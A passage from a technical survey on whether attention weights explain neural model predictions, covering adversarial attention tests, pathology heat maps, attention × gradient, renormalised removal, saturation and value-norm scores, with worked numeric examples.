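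| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights beat the weights that the simple network learned on its own. A weight on position i therefore carries some information about word i, despite the mixing. This result is an average over each dataset, so it doesn't show whether the map for a particular text is right.

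**A trained adversary.** The last row of the table comes from models trained to imitate the original predictions with different attention. For each text, they minimised

TVD(y_a, y_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD is the distance between their predicted probabilities, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets the balance. The same parameters had to work for all texts, which is much harder than finding new weights for one text at a time. The adversaries still had considerable success. On IMDb, one matched the original's F1 score even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. On SST, attention could move almost arbitrarily far with little change in the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that searching text by text had made attention seem considerably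 easier to manipulate than it is. They also confirmed that, on some classification tasks, an LSTM model can reach similar predictions with very different attention weights.

The reply answers the claim that alternative weights disqualify attention, but not the evidence from weak correlations. It also exposes an ambiguity in the adversarial test. An adversary trained from scratch has its own encoder states, and Meister and colleagues suggest that it moves information to the positions it attends to. Its heat map could then describe its own states accurately and still differ from the original model's. The last row of the table fits this reading. On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights were worse guides to the words than equal weights, although the adversary itself predicted well. On anaemia, its weights were as good as the original's, perhaps because they had stayed closer to the originals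 and a few words decide the diagnosis.

### Later arguments for and against

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, defended attention as a guide to how informative encoder states are. They grouped the states from all test texts by attention rank (all the top-ranked states together, then all the second-ranked, and so on) and estimated how much information each group carried about the output. For a BiLSTM with additive attention, ranking the groups by information gave nearly the same order as ranking them by attention, with an average weighted τ of 0.92. Averaged over encoders, the weighted τ was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention.

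They also ran Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training, and the match fell by no more than 0.09, as one would expect if information moves along with the attention. But their method pools states across texts, so it shows that highly ranked states are informative in general, not that the top state drove a given prediction. They also point out that their analysis does not extend to the input words. An informative state may simply be a good summary of the whole text.

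Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why anyone would use attention to measure importance. Most papers in the debate were about which input words mattered to a prediction, and were implicitly written for model developers, who need explanations to be faithful more than plausible. Input saliency methods, such as input gradients and leave-one-out, address that question directly and cover the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe one point in that computation, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves.

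They consider the extra code and computation a weak objection to saliency methods, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They acknowledge that saliency methods also have limits. Some give unreliable results, and those that delete words have the same weakness as removal tests. Their argument also depends on the stated goal. They think it is worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model, and they cite an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

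Most of the evidence so far comes from classifying single texts, where attention may matter least. Bastings and Filippova note that random weights barely hurt text classifiers, while equal weights badly hurt translation systems. One study that Bibal and colleagues review compares attention over a single text to a gate that lets more or less of each state through. Poor results on single texts therefore may not carry over to translation or question answering.

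### Heat maps in pathology

Additive attention remains common in computational pathology, where models predict a diagnosis from a digital image of a tissue slide. The image is too large to process at once, so software cuts it into patches, sometimes tens of thousands. A pretrained encoder turns each patch into a vector, and an attention layer combines these into one vector for the whole slide. Training uses only slide-level labels, an arrangement called multiple-instance learning. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) introduced the attention version and stated that its weights could produce a reliable heat map. *FOCUS* (2026), which presents a model for brain and spinal cord tissue examined during surgery, still uses such maps to check whether predictions rest on medically meaningful regions.

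In the standard design, the encoder processes each patch separately, so the weight on a patch applies to that patch alone. Without the problem of mixed states, these models are a cleaner test of raw attention than recurrent text classifiers. But *GCE-MIL* (2026) observes that training optimises the weights only for accurate classification, and users then treat them as evidence.

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, ran the largest comparison, with ten datasets and 60 combinations of task, encoder and model. They removed patches one per cent at a time, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two curves of model output. A faithful score gives a large area, because the output changes quickly when the highest-scoring patches are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are. They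 argue that removing patches is a fairer test here than in most fields, since these models routinely handle slides with different numbers of patches.

Attention maps were almost always much less faithful than the three best methods, and fell into the same group as random scores. The best method on average gave the model one patch at a time and recorded its prediction. Attention came closer to the three best methods in classification than in predicting a quantity or a patient's survival.

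This failure is partly because attention weights have no sign. The test follows the output in one direction, so a score does badly if it ranks patches that lower the output alongside patches that raise it. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues show a slide on which attention highlighted much the same structures as the better methods, but did not show which ones raised the predicted value and which lowered it.

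*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) measures supporting and contrary evidence separately in an artificial task. The model classified sets of handwritten digits, and the rule that defined the classes determined which digits supported the label and which counted against it. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, raw attention scored 86.8 at finding supporting digits, against 30.6 for random scores. Treating low attention as a sign of contrary evidence and averaging the two results gave 53.1, which implies a worse-than-random score of about 19 for contrary evidence alone. Scoring each digit by giving it to the model on its own gave about 88 both for supporting digits and for the average.

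Raw attention can therefore work well when all the relevant evidence supports the same conclusion. On CAMELYON16, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, Chraki and colleagues report that standard attention scored 93.2 at locating tumour patches. A transformer-based model that lets patches exchange information classified the slides slightly better, but its attention scored only 28.2 on localisation. The comparison is not exact because the transformer's map combines several layers, but mixing information between patches would produce such a drop.

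Attention maps are harder to interpret for slides without a tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) found strong false hot spots in the maps of tumour-free slides from the same dataset. Such hot spots are more likely because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1 even if no patch is relevant, and the usual colour scale then stretches the weights so that the highest always gets the brightest colour. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* reports a related fault in models that detect the spread of breast cancer, whose attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction.

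### Signs of trouble

Several warning signs need no gradients, and some are visible in a single heat map.

If the top weight falls on a full stop or another token with little meaning, the map is misleading as a map of words. It may still be correct about the encoder states, because the state at the end of a sentence can summarise what came before. The token may also be an attention sink. Across a dataset, it helps to compare punctuation's share of attention with its share of tokens, as Mohankumar and colleagues did.

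When attention weights are nearly uniform, small changes can reorder the ranking. With 20 tokens, an equal share is 0.05. Weights of 0.051 and 0.049 differ by only 0.04 in energy (the score before softmax), but a stretched colour scale can make them look far apart. Wen and colleagues found that attention tracked informative states poorly in models whose weights were close together. The printed weights are more useful than the colours, and it helps to compare the largest one with 1/n, the equal share for n tokens.

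Shuffling the attention weights takes little more computation than reading them, because only the context vector and the readout need recomputing. If the output hardly changes over many shuffles, the prediction does not depend on which token got which weight, so ranking tokens by weight cannot explain it. The likely cause is that the value vectors are similar, at least in the directions the readout uses.

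Detecting instability between seeds requires training the model more than once. If two equally accurate models highlight different words in the same text, each map may still be accurate about its own model, but neither can support a general claim about which words, or which tissue, indicate the diagnosis.

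## Multiplying attention by its gradient

Multiplying an attention weight α_i by its gradient accounts for the value vector and the readout, which the weight alone leaves out. The product estimates how much the output would decrease if α_i fell to zero.

### The product as an estimate of removal

Treat the output as a function of the attention weights and hold the rest of the model fixed. The gradient is the slope of this function at the current weights. If the slope stayed the same all the way down to α_i = 0, the output would fall by the slope times the distance:

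y(with α_i) − y(with α_i = 0) ≈ α_i · ∂y/∂α_i

Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the weight were set to zero. The gradient alone measures the change in the output per unit of weight. A token with a gradient of 5 and a weight of 0.001 may have the largest gradient in the text, but setting its weight to zero lowers the output by only about 0.005.

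With the linear readout y = w·c + b, the gradient is constant, so attention times gradient equals the exact drop in y under plain removal. In the four-token restaurant review, removing "awful" lowers y from 0.59 to −0.31, a drop of 0.90, and removing "friendly" raises y to 0.99. Plain removal doesn't change the other tokens' terms, so the drops add up. Removing several tokens lowers y by the sum of their scores, and removing all of them leaves only b.

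With a curved readout, the estimate has an error. Removing token i moves the context vector by −α_i v_i. If H is the Hessian of the readout (the matrix of its second derivatives) at c, then

loss ≈ α_i · ∂y/∂α_i − ½ (α_i v_i)ᵀ H (α_i v_i)

The correction grows with the square of the length of the removed vector, so halving a token's weight halves its first-order term but quarters the correction. The estimate therefore tends to be good for the many tokens with small weights and worst for the few with large weights, which matter most to readers of a heat map.

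### What the score leaves out

Attention × gradient ignores a token's influence on the attention weights themselves. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what this omits in a small model with one layer of scaled dot-product attention and a linear readout. For a single attention head, their Theorem 4.1 gives the gradient with respect to the token's embedding x_i as

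∂y/∂x_i = α_i W_vᵀ w + α_i (w·v_i − w·c) · W_kᵀ q / √d

W_v and W_k are the matrices that turn the embedding into a value and a key, and d is the dimension of the key. The value term, before the plus sign, describes how the output changes when x_i changes the value vector and the attention weights stay fixed. The attention term, after the plus sign, describes how x_i affects the weights through its key.

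Taking the dot product of both terms with x_i relates input × gradient to attention × gradient. The value term becomes α_i w·v_i, which is attention × gradient. The attention term becomes α_i (w·v_i − w·c) times the energy e_i. Input × gradient in this model is therefore attention × gradient plus a correction for the effect of x_i on the attention weights.

The correction can be large. If the energies in the four-token example came from such a model, "awful" would go from 0.90 to 1.69, and the full stop from 0.04 to −0.23. The correction is zero when w·v_i equals w·c, which means the token's value vector has the same effect on the output as the weighted average of all the value vectors. In additive attention, only the last factor of the attention term differs, because the energy depends on the key through tanh.

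Lopardo and colleagues also derived what LIME computes for this model. For long texts in which every token is different, the coefficient of a token approaches

1.5 × (α_i w·v_i − α′_i w·v′_i)

where α′_i and v′_i belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in place of deleted words, in a text made up entirely of placeholders. LIME only observes predictions on altered texts, yet it arrives at attention × gradient, measured against a baseline. This supports the product as the main term of an explanation in a one-layer model. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors may build up in deeper networks.

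### Tests on text classifiers

In their removal experiments, Serrano and Smith compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, gradient, and the product of attention weight and gradient. They trained 24 classifiers with additive attention to predict either the topic of Yahoo Answers questions or the star rating of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Half the models were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. The others were hierarchical, with attention over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences. They trained each design with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or no encoder. In every test, they changed only the final attention layer.

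Serrano and Smith began by zeroing one attention weight at a time. Zeroing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than zeroing a random one, and most exceptions were near ties. But the difference between the two effects was often close to zero, even when the weights were 0.4 apart. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, although these models usually attend to ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that several sentences in a text often carry enough evidence for the decision on their own.

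In all 24 models, the top item by attention times gradient flipped the decision more often than the top item by attention alone. The top item by gradient alone flipped it less often than the top item by attention in 14 of the models. The first-order argument explains this, because ranking by gradient alone can put a token with a large gradient but almost no attention weight first.

They then counted the removals that each ranking needed to flip the decision. In the four-token example, the attention ranking removes the full stop and then "awful" before y falls below zero, while the product ranking removes "awful" first and flips the decision at once. The trained models with encoders behaved similarly:

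- In every one of these 16 models, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse.
- In ten of them, it found a smaller decision-flipping set than attention for more than half of the texts.
- The product ranking often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient ranking, though not always.

In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. The product of the two was still often the most efficient ranking. The experiment somewhat favours the gradient-based rankings, since they use the gradient of the predicted class's probability, and the decision flips when that probability falls below another class's. Serrano and Smith do not consider any of the rankings optimal, because there may be smaller sets that flip the decision and that none of the rankings finds.

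Chrysostomou and Aletras ran a stricter test in 2021. They deleted tokens from the text itself, so the encoder had to recompute every state, and the results bear on words as well as encoder states. The table shows averages over five encoders and five datasets for their standard models:

| Attention type | Measure | Raw attention | Gradient | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| additive | decisions flipped by deleting the top token | 8.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
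| scaled dot-product | decisions flipped by deleting the top token | 5.4% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| additive | tokens deleted before a flip | 44% | 36% | 32% |
| scaled dot-product | tokens deleted before a flip | 60% | 42% | 41% |

The product comes first in every row, but deleting its top token rarely changes the decision. With additive attention, 88 per cent of decisions stay the same. The product's advantage also depends on how much the encoder mixes information between words. Averaged over both types of attention, deleting the product's top token flipped 13.7 per cent of decisions with an encoder that processes each word separately, compared with 8.0 per cent for raw attention. With BERT, the figures were 5.7 and 4.8 per cent.

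The same paper's main proposal, Task-Scaling, multiplies each value vector by a number that the model learns for that word, regardless of context. The gradient includes this number, but the attention weight does not. Raw attention became a worse guide when the model could express a word's importance outside the weights. With the simplest version of Task-Scaling and additive attention, flips from deleting the top token fell from 8.4 to 7.3 per cent for raw attention and rose from 11.7 to 14.0 per cent for the product.

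Chrysostomou and Aletras also report results for methods that cover the whole network. For the standard additive models, averaging their figures over the same encoders and datasets gives 35 per cent of tokens deleted before the prediction flips for integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank input), 41 per cent for input × gradient, and 42 per cent for leaving out one word at a time. The figure for attention times gradient is 32 per cent, which is respectable for a score that skips the encoder, although all these models predate current language models.

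Huang and Chan (2026), writing about current language models, still describe combinations of gradient and attention as an improvement on raw attention. They add that a model that generates text needs a separate attribution for each generated token, because each token is a new prediction.

### Choosing the output and the sign

With several classes, the ranking can depend on whether the score explains a logit or a probability, because the gradient of a probability subtracts the token's average effect on all the logits. Suppose a topic classifier with a linear readout and no constant reads two tokens, "today" and "match", each with a weight of 0.5. For the classes sport, politics and business, the gradients of the three logits are 3, 3 and 3 for "today" and 1, 0 and −1 for "match". The logits are then 2, 1.5 and 1, and the probabilities 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Attention × gradient depends heavily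 on the output:

| Output | today | match |
|---|---|---|
| logit of sport | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| probability of sport | 0 | 0.17 |
| logit of sport minus logit of politics | 0 | 0.5 |
| logit of sport minus logit of business | 0 | 1.0 |

"Today" raises all three logits equally, so it cannot explain why the model chose sport. It still gets the highest score when the gradient is taken from the sport logit alone. Using the difference between two logits avoids this, and the gradient of the difference, unlike that of the probability, does not shrink when the model is confident. However, someone has to choose the other class. The runner-up is a sensible default, and a caption such as "sport rather than politics" makes the choice clear.

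Some implementations differentiate the training loss because the training code already computes it. The usual loss is −log p for the correct label. Using it reverses the gradient's sign, and when the model is wrong, the scores explain a class that the model did not choose. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (2023) scores input tokens using the predicted logit instead of the loss, so that the scores explain the prediction.

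Users also have to choose how to handle the sign of the scores. Signed scores suit most explanations of a single prediction because they show evidence for and against it. Absolute scores are better for finding every token that mattered. Clipped scores, in which negatives become zero, show only supporting evidence.

Positive and negative scores can cancel when averaged over many texts. A word that scores 0.9 in one text and −0.9 in another averages to zero, although it mattered in both. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) avoid this by taking absolute values before averaging. They study attribution patching, which uses an internal activation's gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation in a language model.

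### When the other weights take up the slack

The product is exact for plain removal, but Serrano and Smith used renormalised removal, which can give a different answer even with a linear readout. Without token i, the context vector becomes (c − α_i v_i)/(1 − α_i). Subtracting the new output from the old one gives

loss = α_i/(1 − α_i) · (w·v_i − w·c)

When b = 0, as in the four-token example, w·c is simply y. The next table compares this loss with attention × gradient and with the energy gradient ∂y/∂e_i, which equals α_i (w·v_i − w·c). A positive number means the token supports the "negative review" output.

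| Token | Attention × gradient (loss under plain removal) | Loss under renormalised removal | Energy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.04 | −0.327 | −0.196 |
| friendly | −0.40 | −0.648 | −0.518 |
| awful | 0.90 | 1.033 | 0.723 |
| waiter | 0.05 | −0.010 | −0.009 |

The signs differ for the full stop and "waiter". The full stop adds a little to the output but holds 40 per cent of the attention. When that share goes to the other tokens, whose average effect is stronger, the output rises from 0.59 to 0.917. When α_i is tiny, the loss is close to α_i (w·v_i − w·c), which still differs from α_i w·v_i unless w·c is small compared with w·v_i.

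Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Plain removal measures what the token's own vector adds to the sum. Renormalised removal measures the effect of excluding the token from the softmax, which is equivalent to lowering its energy to minus infinity. Serrano and Smith's test uses renormalised removal, so the product did well there even though it does not match what the test measures. A ranking by the renormalised formula might have done better, but they did not include one.

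When the readout is linear, the energy gradient has the same sign as the renormalised loss, because the two differ only by the factor 1/(1 − α_i). But the gradient can be much smaller than the loss when one weight is close to 1, because the softmax is then nearly flat and a small change in energy barely changes the weights. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.99 and a gradient of 3, and another has a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of −2, so the output is 2.95. The energy gradient of the first token is about 0.05, but removing that token leaves only the other one and lowers the output to −2, a loss of 4.95.

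Kramár and colleagues found this problem in language models when they estimated the effect of replacing a query or a key. Their remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly, multiply the change in each attention weight by the gradient for that weight, and add up the products. In a test on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, this step accounted for most of the reduction in important components that the plain estimate had missed. Applied to the removal of one token, the same recipe gives

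estimated loss = α_i/(1 − α_i) · (∂y/∂α_i − Σ_j α_j ∂y/∂α_j)

With a linear readout, this equals the renormalised loss exactly. It uses only the weights and gradients that attention × gradient already requires, so anyone who wants to explain renormalised removal can get it with almost no extra computation.

### A shared component in the value vectors

Take the four-token model, add (10, 0) to every value vector and subtract 10 from the output. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the addition raises w·c by exactly 10 and the subtraction cancels it. The new model gives the same output as the old one for any set of weights that the softmax can produce. Its attention × gradient scores are very different:

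| Token | Original model | Shifted model | Energy gradient in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.04 | 4.04 | −0.196 |
| friendly | −0.40 | 1.60 | −0.518 |
| awful | 0.90 | 3.90 | 0.723 |
| waiter | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.009 |

The full stop now ranks first, and "friendly" seems to support a negative review. The scores still add up to y − b, which is now 10.59 because b has changed to −10.

Adding a vector u to every value vector adds α_i w·u to each score, which is a multiple of raw attention. The stronger this shared component, the more the product's ranking resembles the attention ranking. A model can divide a constant between its value vectors and its bias in any way without changing its predictions, so fitting the predictions does not determine the division. Shared components occur in practice. Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTM states within a text often point in similar directions.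 Such components distort the product whenever w·u is large.

A plain removal test cannot detect the problem, because its results match the scores exactly. Setting the full stop's weight to zero lowers the output by 0.04 in the original model and by 4.04 in the shifted model. The two models give the same output only while the weights sum to 1, and plain removal breaks that condition. Renormalised removal keeps the sum at 1, so it changes the output by the same amount in both models. The energy gradients are also the same in both models. The formulas for renormalised removal and the energy gradient both contain the difference w·v_i − w·c, in which the shift cancels.

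The centred scores, or energy gradients, sum to zero over the tokens of a text, so they cannot divide the output among the tokens. They show which tokens pull the output above or below the weighted average.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious limitation. Consider three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and values 1, 1 and 0. If one of the first two tokens loses its attention, the softmax passes most of it to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at about 1. The energy gradients for these two tokens are therefore close to zero, and so is the loss when either one is removed and the remaining weights are renormalised. The output falls only when both tokens lose their attention. Attention × gradient gives each of the two a score of 0.5.

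Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that the energy gradient becomes small whenever the tokens with non-negligible weights have equal gradients, even if those gradients are large. They searched for it in language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They examined the top 1 per cent of attention weights, ranked by attention × gradient, for cases where the tokens with weights above 0.01 had nearly equal gradients. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

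Their remedy flattens the softmax during the backward pass. This brings tokens with different values into the comparison and approximates the effect of removing several tokens together. They acknowledge that this is the right quantity only if the change of interest would affect those tokens together. When two sentences repeat the same complaint, a reader might reasonably want the score to show either that neither sentence is necessary or that both are evidence.

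Computing both the product and the centred score is therefore useful. If a token has a high product but a centred score near zero, its value vector resembles the weighted average of the others, at least in the direction that the readout uses. The part they share may be a constant with no information or the same evidence repeated in several places. Comparing the value vectors with those from other texts can help to distinguish these cases, since a constant appears in every text.

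### Outputs that have levelled off

The gradient can also fail when the output has reached its maximum. Let y = min(1, s), and let two tokens each add 1 to s, for example with attention weights of 0.5 and w·v_i = 2. Then s = 2 and y = 1. A small change in either weight leaves s above 1, so both gradients, and therefore both attention × gradient scores, are zero, even though the output would be 0 without the two tokens.

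Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network of this kind to show that removing one input at a time also fails. Removing either token leaves s = 1 and y = 1, so a removal test would agree with the zero scores. Centring does not help, because every gradient in the formula is zero.

Using a logit avoids flattening from the final softmax, but not flattening inside the readout. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested this on Inception, an image classifier, by scaling images from black to full brightness. For most images, the output levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness, and the scores before the softmax also levelled off. The paper suggests that well-trained models may be especially prone to this, because gradients fade once a model has learned the important features and its inputs lie far from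 the decision boundary.

One remedy is to follow the output on its way up. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scale all the attention weights of a layer from zero to their actual values and average the gradient along the way:

score_i = α_i · ∫₀¹ ∂y(tα)/∂α_i dt

Here t is the fraction of the actual weights. In the example, s = 2t, so the gradient for each token is 2 until t reaches one half and 0 afterwards. The average gradient is 1, so each token scores 0.5 and the scores add up to the output. In practice, Hao and colleagues use 20 steps, which requires 20 gradients instead of the one needed for the ordinary product. Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with its value on a reference input. It also gives each token 0.5 and needs only one backward pass.

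Hao and colleagues compared their integrated score with a version of attention × gradient by using each to decide which attention heads to delete from BERT. The two performed similarly overall, but the integrated score did better under heavy pruning on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. With only 10 per cent of the heads left, accuracy was about 60 per cent with the integrated score and about 40 per cent with attention × gradient. This is indirect evidence about scores for single tokens, since a head's importance combines many attention weights.

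Zero attention is a questionable starting point for the path. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) objects that such methods assume a neutral reference state, which is hard to find in a transformer because other heads and the connections that bypass attention remain active. A single attention layer has a similar problem. Setting all its weights to zero makes the context vector zero, but the softmax never produces all-zero weights. Integration deals with saturation but does not correct for a shared component in the value vectors. With a linear readout, the integrated score reduces to attention × gradient, so it would again rank the full stop first in the shifted four-token model.

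### Estimating the error from curvature

Attention × gradient can also be inaccurate when the output curves without becoming completely flat. Suppose a review has a logit of 6 and one token contributes 8 to it. Without the token, the logit is −2 and the decision flips. Attention × gradient gives the exact loss of 8 when applied to the logit. When applied to the probability, it gives a loss of only 0.02, although the probability actually falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119.

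Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse this error for attribution patching. If Δ̂ is the first-order estimate and δ the change in the activation, the leading part of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. For attention × gradient, the activation is α_i and δ is −α_i. They turn the error into a reliability score:

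R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

An R well below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, while an R near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the token in the review, R is about 4. Computing R requires one additional backward pass, without removing anything.

The same quantity can correct the estimate, but one correction is not always enough. Here it raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.10, while the true value is 0.88. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into several steps and apply the correction at each. With five steps, the estimate is 0.92.

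They tested these corrections on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five most influential components, the first-order error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. The results varied by task:

| Model and task | First-order error | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, working out which name a sentence refers to | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
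| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, working out which name a sentence refers to | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction helped little with recalling facts, and a single step made the estimates worse in the small Pythia model. There, a threshold of 0.3 on the reliability score caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the score is better for choosing which estimates to check than which to discard. Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error came from the network after the component rather than from the component's own activation function. For an attention layer, that would make the readout the first place to look for error. Their figures are for whole heads and neurons, so they do not measure the error for individual attention weights.

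Second derivatives can detect only some of the effects that a zero gradient misses. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add them to their token scores because an output can have zero slope and still respond to a larger change. This works if the output curves at the current point. In the example with y = min(1, s), the plateau is flat, so the second derivatives are also zero. HETA also masks each token and measures how the prediction changes, but masking one of two redundant tokens would still show no change.

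Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that the errors of many components on one prompt have the same sign. They measure a small representative sample of components and add the median error to the estimates they did not check. They use the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

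Using the gradient to estimate how zeroing a weight changes the loss saves important computation in a language model with thousands of components per layer. The estimate is rarely necessary in a classifier with one attention layer, because zeroing a weight requires recomputing only the context vector and the readout. A program can compute the exact loss for every token of a review in a single batch, with or without rescaling the other weights.

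## Multiplying attention by the norm of the value vector

Attention × value norm, α_i‖v_i‖, is the length of the vector that token i adds to the context vector, so a token with a short value vector can get a low score even when its attention weight is large. Computing the score requires no gradient and no choice of output, so a token gets the same score for every class the model could predict.

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the score partly to explain an odd finding about BERT. Earlier researchers had observed that BERT puts very large attention weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but that changing those weights barely affects its predictions of masked words. Both observations make sense if the separator's value vector is short.

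### An upper bound on a token's effect

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger, in absolute value, than the product of their lengths. The gradient with respect to an attention weight is the dot product ∇g(c)·v_i, so

|α_i · ∂y/∂α_i| ≤ α_i‖v_i‖ · ‖∇g(c)‖

A token's attention × value norm, multiplied by the norm of the readout gradient, is therefore the largest absolute value that its attention × gradient could take. The gradient norm is the same for all tokens in a text. A token reaches this limit only if its value vector points in exactly the same direction as the readout gradient or in the opposite direction.

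In the four-token restaurant review, the readout vector w = (1, 0) has length 1, so the attention × value norm scores are the limits. "Friendly" and "awful" reach their limits of 0.40 and 0.90. "Waiter" has the highest limit, 1.00, but its attention × gradient score is only 0.05. The attention × value norm score measures how much a token could matter, but not how much it does matter or in which direction.

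Low scores are more informative than high ones. The full stop scores 0.057, so plain removal cannot change the output by more than 0.057, whichever direction the readout uses. Removing several tokens moves the context vector by at most the sum of their scores, so if the 50 lowest-scoring tokens of a long review add up to 0.02, one can ignore them all.

With a curved readout, the inequality above limits only the slope. Plain removal changes the output by at most L·α_i‖v_i‖, where L replaces ‖∇g(c)‖ and is the greatest length of the readout gradient between the old context vector and the new one. This limit also holds when the output has levelled off. In the earlier example of two tokens that each push the output to its maximum, attention × gradient is zero for both, but attention × value norm is not. This is only a small advantage, since an irrelevant token with a long value vector would also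 get a positive score.

### When the other weights are rescaled

The limit does not apply to renormalised removal, which also enlarges the weights of the remaining tokens. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, study this kind of removal in order to decide which tokens a language model can delete from its key-value cache, the stored keys and values that *KVCompose* also compresses. Removing token i moves the context vector by

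α_i/(1 − α_i) · (c − v_i)

What counts here is the distance between the value vector and the context vector, not the length of the value vector. If v_i is close to zero, the shift is about α_i/(1 − α_i) times c, which is large for a token with a large weight. The two quantities differ considerably in the restaurant review:

| Token | Attention × value norm | Length of the shift under renormalised removal |
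|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.057 | 0.71 |
| friendly | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| awful | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| waiter | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The full stop causes a large shift because its attention passes to the other tokens. According to *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a token is important only if it receives a noticeable amount of attention and its value differs from the current attention output. A near-zero value vector differs from the output whenever the output is not near zero.

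Attention × value norm can still help to limit the shift. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CriticalKV*, derive a worst-case bound for removing any set of tokens. For a single token, it reduces to

shift ≤ α_i‖v_i‖ + α_i/(1 − α_i) · Σ_{j≠i} α_j‖v_j‖

The first term is the token's own score. The second comes from rescaling the other tokens and does not contain v_i. For the full stop, the terms are 0.06 and 1.53, and the bound is correct but more than twice the true shift.

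Feng and colleagues used the bound to improve three existing methods that choose which tokens to keep by attention weight. They still chose some tokens by weight alone, because keeping tokens with a high attention × value norm is sure to lower the bound only if the kept tokens hold more than half of the attention. They chose the rest by attention × value norm. This cut the quality loss from compression by more than half on average across 29 datasets and three language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

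That is good evidence that the norm adds information about which tokens a language model needs, although *KVCompose* settled on attention alone for a similar task. In *DropKV*, Zhang and colleagues score each token by the length of the exact shift in the output when that token is removed. They report that, when the model keeps only 5 or 10 per cent of its cache, this gives higher accuracy than earlier methods that use value vectors. The value vector's distance from the output therefore seems a better choice than its norm for predicting the effect of renormalised removal, and it takes little more computation.

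### Vector lengths in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran their main experiment on BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They gave it 992 sequences from Wikipedia, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and averaging 122 tokens. For the value vector they used

f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

where x is the vector that enters the layer, W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the output projection. The vectors entering the layers had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean) of 0.12 on average, compared with the 0.22 given earlier for the vectors f(x). Most of the spread therefore came from the transformation, which stretches some directions more than others.

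They then compared attention weights with norms for different kinds of token, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders:

| Tokens | Correlation between weight and norm |
|---|---|
| separator | −0.69 |
| classification token at the start | −0.34 |
| commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| all others | −0.06 |

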